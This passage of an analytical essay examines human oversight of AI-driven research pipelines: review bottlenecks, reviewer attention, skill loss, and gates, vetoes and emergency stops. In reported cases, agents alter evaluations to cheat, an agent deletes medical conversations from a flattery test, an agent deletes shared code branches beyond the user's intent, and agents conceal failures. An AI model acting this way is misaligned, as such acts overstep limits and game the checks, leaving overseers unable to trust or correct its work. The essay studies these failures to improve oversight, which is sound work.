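Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that autoresearch ran 700 experiments in two days, or 350 a day. If a bad change enters such a loop and people take 0.1 day to respond, 35 more experiments build on it. A half-day delay raises that to 175, and a two-day delay to 700, as many as in the whole run.

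Most of those experiments don't change the code, because the loop kept only about ten changes a day. A half-day delay therefore puts about five kept changes on top of the bad one. Those five looked like improvements when tested with the bad change, but may not be improvements without it. Some of the 170 discarded experiments might also have helped if the agent had tried them without the bad change. Removing the bad change is quick, but finding out which of the 175 results still hold means rerunning many of them.

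Halving the pipeline's speed reduces exposure as much as halving the response time. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, left autoresearch running overnight on company data, and it completed 37 experiments. At Karpathy's pace, it would have completed about 117 in eight hours.

Karpathy expects AI companies to speed up, using swarms of agents that tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones while humans "(optionally) contribute on the edges." If people respond no faster, ten loops running in parallel will do ten times as much work as one before anyone intervenes.

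### Amdahl's law and the review bottleneck

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a code change takes ten hours, eight to write and two to review. If AI writes it ten times faster, the change takes 2.8 hours, which is 3.6 times faster overall. If AI writes it a hundred times faster, the change takes 2.08 hours, which is 4.8 times faster overall, and review's share of the time rises from 20% to 96%. Faster writing can never bring the total below the two hours that review takes.

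Anthropic says human code review became "a new bottleneck" as its staff pushed more code through the organization. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had spent one hour a day on review in 2024, and review time had grown in proportion to the amount of code, they would now spend eight hours a day on it.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. That caveat matters less for review workload, since reviewers have to read the unnecessary lines too.

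The volume of code changes is also growing outside AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

As long as every change has to wait for a person, this bottleneck also keeps the pipeline from moving faster than people can review its work. A company that wants the rest of the speedup therefore has a strong reason to remove the wait.

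Lopopolo's team at OpenAI made human review optional after human capacity to check quality became the bottleneck. In five months, three engineers, later seven, produced about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. The code came in roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), averaging about 670 lines each. At the team's rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines daily to review everything. The team gave most reviewing to agents and kept few checks that could block a change, on the grounds that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive."

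Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible where agents produce less, but a high volume of work doesn't justify it on its own. Errors are easy to correct if someone notices them soon and can undo them. That may well be the case for an internal software product with a few hundred users, but it is less so for a training run, where correcting an error may mean retraining the model. Even on Lopopolo's project, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until they found that this "didn't scale" and gave most of the cleanup to agents too.

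Other teams limit what enters the review queue. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that when one part of a pipeline becomes much faster, people need to throttle its input. He points to Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. This keeps the queue short but turns away some good changes, and a company racing its competitors will be reluctant to do the same.

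### Review in open-source AI projects

Teams can also keep up by looking less closely at each change. This is hard to see from outside a company, but open-source projects review changes in public. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

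Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. The share of pull requests that a second person reviewed barely changed. It stayed near 80% for pull requests with no detectable AI involvement and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI involvement. This gap disappears when repositories are weighted by number of contributors rather than pull requests.

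Reviewers wrote much less per line, however. Bodkin and colleagues counted the comments people left on specific lines of code. By June 2026, the number per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for pull requests without detected AI use and to 36% of that level for those with it. Their monthly totals also make it possible to work out how many comments each pull request received:

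| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Most of the fall comes from longer changes, because comments per change dropped by only about a quarter. In June 2026, people left about one comment per pull request whether or not AI had visibly helped to write it. One explanation is that reviewers give each change roughly the same attention, however long it is. In that case, the queue would look healthy while each review covered the code less thoroughly.

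Review comments per line of code may have fallen for reasons other than less careful review. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would comment on. Better code needs fewer comments, automated reviewers may already have caught the obvious faults, and a person can read carefully without writing anything. Bodkin and colleagues treat comments as a proxy for attention and don't take a fall in comments as proof of poor understanding.

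Traces of AI appeared in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, but this is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. The group with "no AI detected" therefore certainly includes some AI-written code, which makes comparisons between the two groups less reliable than the change over time. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, which have their own review tools and stronger reasons to move fast.

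The figures above leave out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. These accounts receive the least human review, and their share of merged pull requests rose from 5% to 15%. People reviewed about half of the accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%, so much of the drop comes from projects that joined the sample later.

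### The argument from speed

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. A stronger claim is that people can't oversee anything that runs faster than they can read:

1. To oversee a step, a person has to understand it, which means reading about it.
2. People's reading speed hardly changes, and companies can train new reviewers only slowly.
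3. Agents' output grows much faster than that.
4. So a growing share of the steps goes unread.
5. So people can't oversee a pipeline that runs faster than they can read.

The second and third premises fit the evidence from Anthropic and GitHub, and the fourth follows from them. The first is open to challenge, because a person who has read the right 50 of a pipeline's 50,000 steps may understand it well enough to control it.

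Many steps need no human decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If research agents had the same rate and took 100,000 actions a day, people would still face 800 irreversible actions a day, sixteen times what the reviewers in the queue example can handle. The 0.8% is uncertain because Claude did the classifying and saw each action in isolation, so it could miss a series of steps that does lasting harm even though each step looks easy to undo.

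The same study offers some evidence that people can oversee agents without approving every step. New users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much, so the interruptions are weak evidence of whether users would catch something dangerous.

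Asking people to approve everything works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment, so developers with their own code at stake may be more careful.

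People seem to give decisions more thought when the decisions are fewer and larger. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, although some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety.

Letting a classifier choose what to stop therefore makes sense, but it has risks. As the programmer Simon Willison points out, the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under the new system. A user who looks at the work only when Claude stops could be exposed to that risk for nine times as long between checks.

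Another reply to the argument from speed is that the decisions with the highest stakes come slowly. Large training runs last long enough for people to stop them, as OpenAI showed with its two-week pause. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, reports that OpenAI also kept a larger run for a future model on hold while it put new safeguards in place. This is good reason to think people can keep control of when a model trains. They have less control over what goes into it, because agents may have made thousands of small changes to the data and code before anyone proposes the run. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw in a trained model is costly to fix, since the developer has to retrain, and may be impossible to detect.

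People can also check work in batches. Suppose a pipeline collects 50 changes over a day and tests them together. If the batch fails because of one bad change, testers can find it by repeatedly splitting the batch in half, which takes about six more tests, far fewer than testing all 50 changes separately. But the average change waits half a day for its batch to fill, and the method works only for faults that a test can detect.

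Sampling saves more effort. If a share f of the changes is faulty, a random sample of n changes includes at least one faulty change with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this arithmetic to plan audits of whether researchers understand their own work. A 99% chance of finding at least one bad case takes 17 checks if a quarter of the cases are bad, 90 if 5% are bad, and about 4,600 if one in a thousand is bad. Sampling is therefore better suited to discovering that reviewers have stopped paying attention than to catching a rare change that does great damage, which it does poorly.

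The remaining rare, damaging steps can be handled by making anything irreversible wait for a person while the rest goes ahead, but someone must first know which steps are irreversible or important. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old side versions of the code, and the agent tried to delete the shared copies on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. A reviewer could recognize the deletion as irreversible only by knowing where the copies were, and as a mistake only by also knowing what the user wanted.

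A step can also become harder to reverse while it waits for review. A bad file is easy to remove from a dataset until a model trains on it. After that, removing its effect requires a new training run, and if the trained model has generated data for other models, they may need retraining too.

People can oversee a pipeline that runs faster than they can read, but how well they do so depends on how well they, or their tools, choose what to read. The agent that deleted the medical conversations at 1 a.m. did so with a small edit to one file, which anyone could have reversed in seconds. A rule that held back only irreversible steps would have let the edit through.

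## Whether the people in charge understand what they approve

If a rule had sent that edit to a researcher before it took effect, the researcher would have seen some conversations removed from a test file, with an accurate note from the agent explaining that they kept crashing the scoring program. A busy person could have approved the edit in seconds.

That approval would be merely formal if the researcher had the authority to say yes and did so. It would be informed if the researcher also knew what the edit does and what could go wrong, well enough to have refused a bad one. Here, that means knowing that the conversations were about medical advice and that the score no longer covers flattery in such conversations. With full understanding, the researcher could also rebuild the test and explain why the trained model behaves as it does.

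Nobody fully understands a large AI model, so requiring full understanding would rule out even AI research done by hand. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to examine what researchers understand, but they don't expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behavior. Informed approval is a more realistic standard, though working with agents may make it harder to meet.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

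In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job, such as taking over when something unusual goes wrong, and removes the routine practice that would have prepared them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is now happening to people who supervise AI agents. For example, a researcher who hasn't written a scoring program for a year may have to judge whether a crash was a good reason to delete the conversations.

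Several things can go wrong with such a supervisor. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three of them by their usual remedies:

| Problem | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: accepting a machine's output too readily | The researcher believes the agent's note and doesn't open the deleted conversations | Warnings and training in skepticism |
| Loss of vigilance: watching less closely because the machine usually works | After 200 sound edits, the researcher barely looks at the next one | Alerts and closer monitoring |
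| Loss of skill: no longer being able to do the work | The researcher can't tell how to fix the scoring program | Regular practice without the machine |

People can become less vigilant within a single session. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command that came after many others.

Whether someone accepts a machine's output too readily depends on how reliable the machine is. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get about 65% right and the leading model about 94%. If their errors are independent, when only one of them is right, it is the model about nine times in ten. An expert who always deferred to the model would score much better than one who never did, but would also let through all of the model's mistakes, which a reviewer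 is there to catch.

Making people feel responsible seems to reduce automation bias. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary of experiments that Kathleen Mosier and co-authors published in 1996, people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions verified them more and showed less of the bias. This may be partly because careful people tend to feel accountable. Accountability can make people try harder, but it doesn't make them more skilled. It might get the researcher to open the deleted conversations, but the researcher would still have to work out how their absence affects the score.

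### Learning with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on skill, in which developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once.

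Each participant had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the rest worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The researchers had told them to expect the quiz but had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which matters for oversight because a reviewer has to recognize when code is wrong and why. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing their prompts.

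Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |

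The average score, weighted by group size, was about 69% for the twelve people in the bottom three rows, roughly the same as for those who worked by hand, and about 33% for the twelve in the top three rows. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the better engineers may have been the ones who asked questions, so the difference doesn't show that asking questions protects learning.

Other trials disagree about the overall effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them, including one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. In another group of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them do about 0.42 standard deviations worse once they had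 to work alone. In both cases, the effect varied with the kind of help people asked for. People who asked for explanations gained the most in the first, and the harm in the second was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

These trials don't directly test Bainbridge's claim, which was about experts losing a skill through disuse. But learning may matter just as much in a research pipeline. Agents keep producing code and methods that their supervisor has never seen, and a supervisor who only delegates may never learn enough about this work to judge the next decision.

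### How developers and researchers describe their own supervision

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The developers set limits on their agents before giving them a task, worked out a plan with them, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched an agent while it worked.

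Developers found the code difficult to review because they hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" on something as small as changing a font size. If a developer asked the agent to fix a problem, it might also change other parts of the code, and the developer would have to start the whole review again.

The developers had adopted four shortcuts to cope with this:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
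- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying of these, because that is where people are least able to notice mistakes. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The developer admitted to being no judge of Go but said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," which a company's records would show as a complete human review.

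Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Since different models often make the same mistakes, that confidence may have been misplaced.

Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on the developer's understanding of the code when deciding how to combine it with theirs. Others let agents run freely on prototypes but checked important code more carefully. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read. That view is reasonable for a prototype, but harder to defend for a change to how a company trains its models.

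The study is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier not to watch the agents work. Supervising an agent that runs for six hours is probably harder than these interviews suggest.

Some people at AI companies describe being even further from the work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore", as Hvylya reports. Bodkin and colleagues quote several others. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world." An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. By roon's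 estimate, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Selsam probably has the skill to read code. Selsam's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) mentions more than fifteen years of work on AI and early work on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Selsam says that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. Retraining might restore their ability, but it would do little to make them more willing to take ownership.

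These remarks come from a handful of people, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a case for audits. A researcher can also understand a project without reading its code, as the heads of large research teams did long before AI agents. In *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani uses "comprehension debt" to mean the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. This debt grows when only an agent has read the code, but not when a team leader leaves the code to someone on the team who understands it.

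### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their view, current agents overload their users, who have to do their own work while also approving the agent's actions, judging whether each step is safe and anticipating the consequences. The agent produces reasoning, plans and tool results faster than anyone can read them, and a researcher may have several agents running at once. As a result, people make quick judgments and, over time, get less practice at making careful ones.

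Training could make this worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, a model trained on those approvals will learn to write summaries that are easy to approve, even if hard to check. This would be reward hacking with a person as the evaluator. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a real product.

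They answer three objections:

Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents' abilities are growing faster than people can adjust. They seem to dismiss adaptation too quickly. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which suggests some adaptation, and Contractor and Reyes found that AI can help people learn. But people who adapt to agents still can't read a hundred times as much.

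Better tools and explanations can partly solve the problem of people approving work they don't understand, and many have been proposed. But people need judgment to use an explanation, and explanations can also make them trust a system more than they should. A better interface can't help much if a manager rewards people only for how much they approve.

Supporters of human oversight argue that nobody has shown that alignment can make it unnecessary, and that training on human preferences relies on the same fallible human judgments as oversight does. People would also need some form of oversight to find out whether a model was aligned.

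The slogan still goes further than the evidence. Several of the studies behind it concern people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, so they are weak evidence about people whose job is to supervise it. They also suggest that the harm comes from no longer doing the work, so supervisors who regularly did some of it without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, might keep their skills. The interview study is more relevant, but it can't show whether the developers' abilities declined, because the researchers interviewed each of them only once. It also isn't independent support, since Samir Passi is an author of both papers.

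### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin and colleagues define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least understanding of a task that a person must retain, while using AI, for their oversight to be meaningful. Someone below the threshold can still approve work but can't govern it, which they call "empty oversight."

The threshold depends on the person's role. A software engineer doesn't have to remember the syntax of a language, but does have to know what must always be true of the program and how it can fail. Lin and colleagues require three abilities:

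- **Verification** is the ability to find contradictions and unsupported steps in output that reads well.
- **Reconstruction** is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure when the system fails.
- **Boundary awareness** is the ability to recognize when work should stop and go to someone else.

Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being bad at another, so a person has to reach a threshold on all three. An average score would be misleading. Someone who scored 90, 90 and 20 would average 67, but might still let an agent carry on when it should have stopped.

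Lin and colleagues give no value for any of them, but they propose tests that people would take without AI, such as diagnosing a deliberately planted bug, explaining how a program works, or tracing the cause of a past incident. Such tests are clearly possible, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz resembles one. It is harder to decide what score is good enough. The AI group's 50% might be enough to supervise an agent that uses Trio, or the other group's 67% might be too low. We can't tell from the trial, because it didn't test whether people with higher scores caught more of an agent's mistakes.

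Lin and colleagues claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls far enough, but there may be no such threshold. They reason that AI help covers for whatever people have forgotten, so everything seems fine until something unusual happens. That explains why people might discover the loss suddenly, but their understanding could still have declined gradually for years. The paper argues for a position and reports no experiment that could settle this.

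An experiment could look for the threshold by testing people's understanding without AI help, then having them supervise agents whose work contains planted faults. If people who scored above 60% caught most of the faults and those who scored below 50% caught almost none, that would be good evidence of a threshold between the two scores. If the share of faults caught rose steadily with the score, any minimum score would be a decision about how much risk to accept. A minimum could still be useful, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment when the agents changed, because new agents make different mistakes.

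### Is approval without understanding oversight?

Bodkin and colleagues say that approving AI-written work without comprehending it is meaningless. The argument for this can be broken down as follows:

1. To oversee a pipeline, a person has to exercise informed control over what it adopts.
2. A person who doesn't understand a change can't tell whether it is good or bad.
3. So that person approves good and bad changes at the same rate.
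4. A check that passes good and bad changes at the same rate doesn't improve what gets through.
5. So approval without understanding isn't oversight.

The fourth step is arithmetic. If agents propose 49 bad changes for every good one, and a reviewer approves 97% of the good changes and 97% of the bad ones, the approved changes still include 49 bad ones for every good one. The second step is the weakest in the argument, because people often have good reason to accept things they don't understand.

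A compiler, for example, translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers hardly ever read those instructions, but they still control what their software does.

The usual reply is that compilers are well understood, even if their users don't understand them. People designed the compiler to translate by known rules, and the original program specifies exactly what the result should do. By contrast, the instruction "make the model flatter its users less" leaves almost everything open, and an agent follows no fixed rules in carrying it out. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear plant operators, who have to prove their knowledge before they can work. That knowledge rests on well-established theory, and no comparable theory exists for today's AI systems.

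The comparison with compilers does work for results that a proof checker can verify, because a person has to understand the statement but not the proof.

The argument that meaningful approval requires understanding is harder to apply to executives. The head of an AI company may approve a training run without understanding the code, relying on specialists who do, and few people would call that approval meaningless.

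One reply is that an executive can question specialists and hold them responsible. A specialist who hides a known fault may lose a job or a professional license, penalties that don't apply to agents. Agents can answer questions too, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' explanations may not reflect what drove their actions and that agents sometimes conceal failures. A second agent can check the first one's answers, but it may share the first one's mistakes.

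Holding a person responsible has some value even when their approval is only a formality. They can still delay or refuse a change, and Mosier's experiments suggest that people check more carefully when they feel accountable. But Lin and colleagues warn that someone who can't understand the work may end up as only a person to blame. If the job makes understanding impossible, Lin and colleagues would redesign or narrow it, or move the responsibility to whoever set it up that way.

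The executive example also shows that the second step is too strict about what the person who signs must understand. An executive's approval can be informed by other people's understanding, as long as those people really have it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore require only that each important aspect of a piece of research has at least one responsible person who can explain it. Under this requirement, an executive can rely on a well-informed researcher, but not on one who has read only the agent's summary, because then nobody has looked at the conversations that the agent deleted.

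## Where people can intervene in the pipeline

A researcher who understands the work can steer it only at intervention points, which are places where a person can inspect, change, refuse or undo something. Ding and colleagues complain that builders of automated research systems often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person verifies, what information they see, or how anyone tracks their accuracy. An unvalidated result can then pass for one that a human has checked.

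### From the goal to rollback

| Intervention point | What the person sees | What they can change | Cost of a wrong decision | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agents' brief and earlier results | The question, constraints and priorities | Every experiment answers the wrong question | The wording, but not the time spent |
| Evaluator | The test, the scoring code and some scored work | What counts as success | Every score misleads | Yes, by scoring everything again |
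| Permissions and budget | The files, tools, networks and computing time that agents can use | Any of these limits | Wasted computing, or damage outside the pipeline | The limits, but often not the damage |
| Experiment plan | The hypothesis, data, comparison and estimated cost | Any part of the design | A wasted or misleading experiment | Yes, until the run starts |
| Running job | Live charts, logs and alerts | The settings, or whether the job continues | A ruined run, or the loss of a good one | Usually, from the last saved state |
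| Interpretation of results | Scores, raw outputs and the agent's report | The conclusion and what to test next | A false finding that steers later work | Yes, until other work relies on it |
| Adoption into shared code or training | The exact change and the evidence for it | Whether to accept it, and for which projects | A fault in everything built on the change | Code quickly, a trained model only by retraining |
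| Rollback | Earlier versions and what depends on the change | Which version to restore and which results to discard | A fault left in place, or good work lost | Usually, if someone kept the newer version |

Decisions about the goal have the widest effect, so even a small edit to an agent's brief can matter. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a project where an agent designed neural networks. Most changed the brief or how the agent worked. One change added five example directions, and the agent's next set of hypotheses included adaptations of all five.

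Limits on what agents can do apply to every step, and no step has to wait for a person. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such limits on agents that try to improve a small language model by training it further. They restricted the agents to a defined set of operations and fixed the conditions of evaluation. With OpenAI's Codex software, the share of experiments that involved cheating, such as altering the evaluation, fell from 32.9% to 10.5%. With Claude Code, it fell from 8.2% to 4.7%. Neither system's average score dropped. But some experiments still involved cheating, so later checks remain necessary.

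A person who approves an experiment plan can look for problems that no score would reveal. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes BLAZE, a research platform with five human checkpoints. One covers an experiment's computing cost and the sensitivity of its data, and an earlier one covers whether the idea is new and what evidence supports it.

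People step in less often once a job is running. At the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, an agent launches reinforcement learning experiments, reads the logs and fixes the code, and researchers join in only for critical decisions and discussions. In another project, MiniMax let its model spend more than 100 rounds rewriting the software that guides a model's coding work, and the model decided whether to keep or reverse each change. Automatic reversal is fast, but it works only for faults that lower the score.

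Rescuing a job partway through can also make the result misleading. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives a robotics example in which a robot's grip starts to slip and a person completes the lift. If the training system credits the whole attempt to the robot, it may reinforce the grip that failed. Similarly, if a researcher saves a training run by lowering the learning rate by hand, the score shouldn't be credited to the agent's original recipe.

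A count of interventions means little unless it is broken down by type. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a system for materials research, separates corrections to a setup from changes of goal and decisions to stop. In its case study, people gave nine approvals at points where the research could go in different directions. After an intervention, the system continues from the corrected state, so people can fix a mistake without restarting the project.

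### Gates, vetoes, alerts and emergency stops

A gate holds work until someone approves it. A veto lets a person block work that would otherwise go ahead. An alert informs a person but doesn't change what the pipeline does. An emergency stop halts work already under way.

These controls differ most when nobody is watching. Suppose the agent tries to delete the medical conversations from the flattery test at 1 a.m., and the researcher starts work at 8:30. With a gate, the deletion waits until the researcher has reviewed it. With a one-hour veto window, it takes effect at 2 a.m. With an alert, it takes effect immediately and the researcher reads about it in the morning. An emergency stop would halt the experiments that use the altered test, but someone would still have to restore the conversations.

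An alert may not prevent a bad result if nobody has to act on it. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes an automated study that compared eight ways of testing models on small samples. All eight produced results of zero, which made the comparison meaningless. An automatic check flagged the problem, but the run continued and the system wrote a paper about the study. A second check, meant to catch invented numbers, passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements. Pausing the run until someone reviewed the warning would have stopped the study before the writing began.

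A veto works only if people have enough time to notice the proposal, understand it and object. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object. People who have the right to veto anything also may not regularly check the work. In *Agon*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) present a research system in which a human can block any piece of work from advancing. They report that the component that assigns work ran for a month without human intervention. People may have judged during that month that nothing needed blocking, or they may not have looked closely enough to tell. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that organizations have to make workers competent to intervene and encourage them to do it, as well as permit it.

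An emergency stop has to work without the agents' cooperation, and the person on duty needs the authority to use it without waiting for a manager's approval. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends that reports on human oversight specify what triggers an intervention, who may respond and how quickly they can act. Saving a job's state frequently reduces the work lost if someone stops it by mistake, which should make people more willing to stop a job when they are unsure.

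### An experiment with three gates

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two versions of a pipeline that writes social science papers. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the reasoning agents they had in common used identical prompts.

In the unconstrained version, the model also wrote the code that prepared the data and estimated the results, and each stage led automatically to the next. In the constrained version, fixed programs handled the data and estimation, while the model did only reasoning tasks such as proposing questions and interpreting results. A person also had to approve the research question, the strategy for separating cause from coincidence, and publication.

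The researchers ran each version 100 times, 25 on each of four datasets. Three experts, who were not told which version they were marking, judged whether each study was feasible, whether its causal reasoning was credible, and whether its claims matched its results. The unconstrained version failed in 72% of runs and the constrained version in 16%. The gap was widest (88% against 16%) on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, probably the dataset whose subject was least covered in the model's training.

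This comparison can't isolate the effect of the gates, because the fixed programs changed at the same time. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran another 80 studies on two of the datasets, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Share of runs that failed | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and estimation | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Gates lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points, averaged over the two rows, and fixed programs lowered it by 30, averaged over the two columns. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the benefit of fixed programs is fairly clear, but the benefit of gates could be due to chance. In the top row, gates made a difference of three runs out of 20, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

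The definition of failure also favors the gates, because Zhu and colleagues counted it as successful containment when a person found a serious flaw and refused publication. By that rule, a person who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35% of constrained runs lacked credible causal reasoning but only 16% counted as failures, so people apparently held back at least 19 flawed studies. If we count flawed studies whether or not anyone stopped them, the comparison becomes 72% against at least 35%.

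Containment is valuable in a pipeline because a bad result does most of its damage after adoption. But containment is different from producing better research, and its value depends on how many good studies the gates also block, which Zhu and colleagues don't report.

One case shows how a gate and a fixed program can complement each other. The system proposed to measure whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. The question passed the first gate. A fixed diagnostic then showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, so later differences couldn't be attributed to the insurance. The model's early drafts understated this problem, but later rounds of review treated it as a serious defect, and the person at the last gate refused to publish.

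The order of the gates also matters. People had to choose the question before seeing any estimates and approve the strategy before seeing the final estimates, so they couldn't pick whichever version gave the most exciting answer. The same principle applies when AI developers approve a test before agents start optimizing for it.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for dividing a supervisor's attention between a gate and general oversight of the whole workflow:

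share spent at the gate = (1/a) × ln(c × n × a / z)

Here n is the number of candidate outputs the agent generates, a and z measure how productive attention is at the gate and in general oversight, respectively, and c describes how tightly the quality of the candidates clusters. If a is 4, doubling the number of candidates adds 17 percentage points to the gate's share. If the expression after "ln" is 1 or less, the best choice is no gate. The experiment didn't estimate any of these quantities. The advice to spend more time at the gate when there are more candidates also follows directly from the assumption that only the gate reduces the trouble extra candidates cause.

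The experiment also didn't measure how the people at the gates performed. With three gates per run, 100 runs could involve up to 300 decisions, but Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long each one took or whether another person would have decided differently. Their results are encouraging for gates with attentive reviewers but don't show how well tired reviewers would do.

### Seven modes of involvement

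AutoResearchClaw, the system that wrote the paper full of zeros, goes from an idea to a finished paper in 23 stages. Liu and colleagues ran it on ten machine learning topics, once in each of seven modes. They scored every paper from 1 to 10 and counted a score of at least 5 as acceptance.

| Mode | Where intervention takes place | Accepted papers from 10 topics | Mean score of completed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
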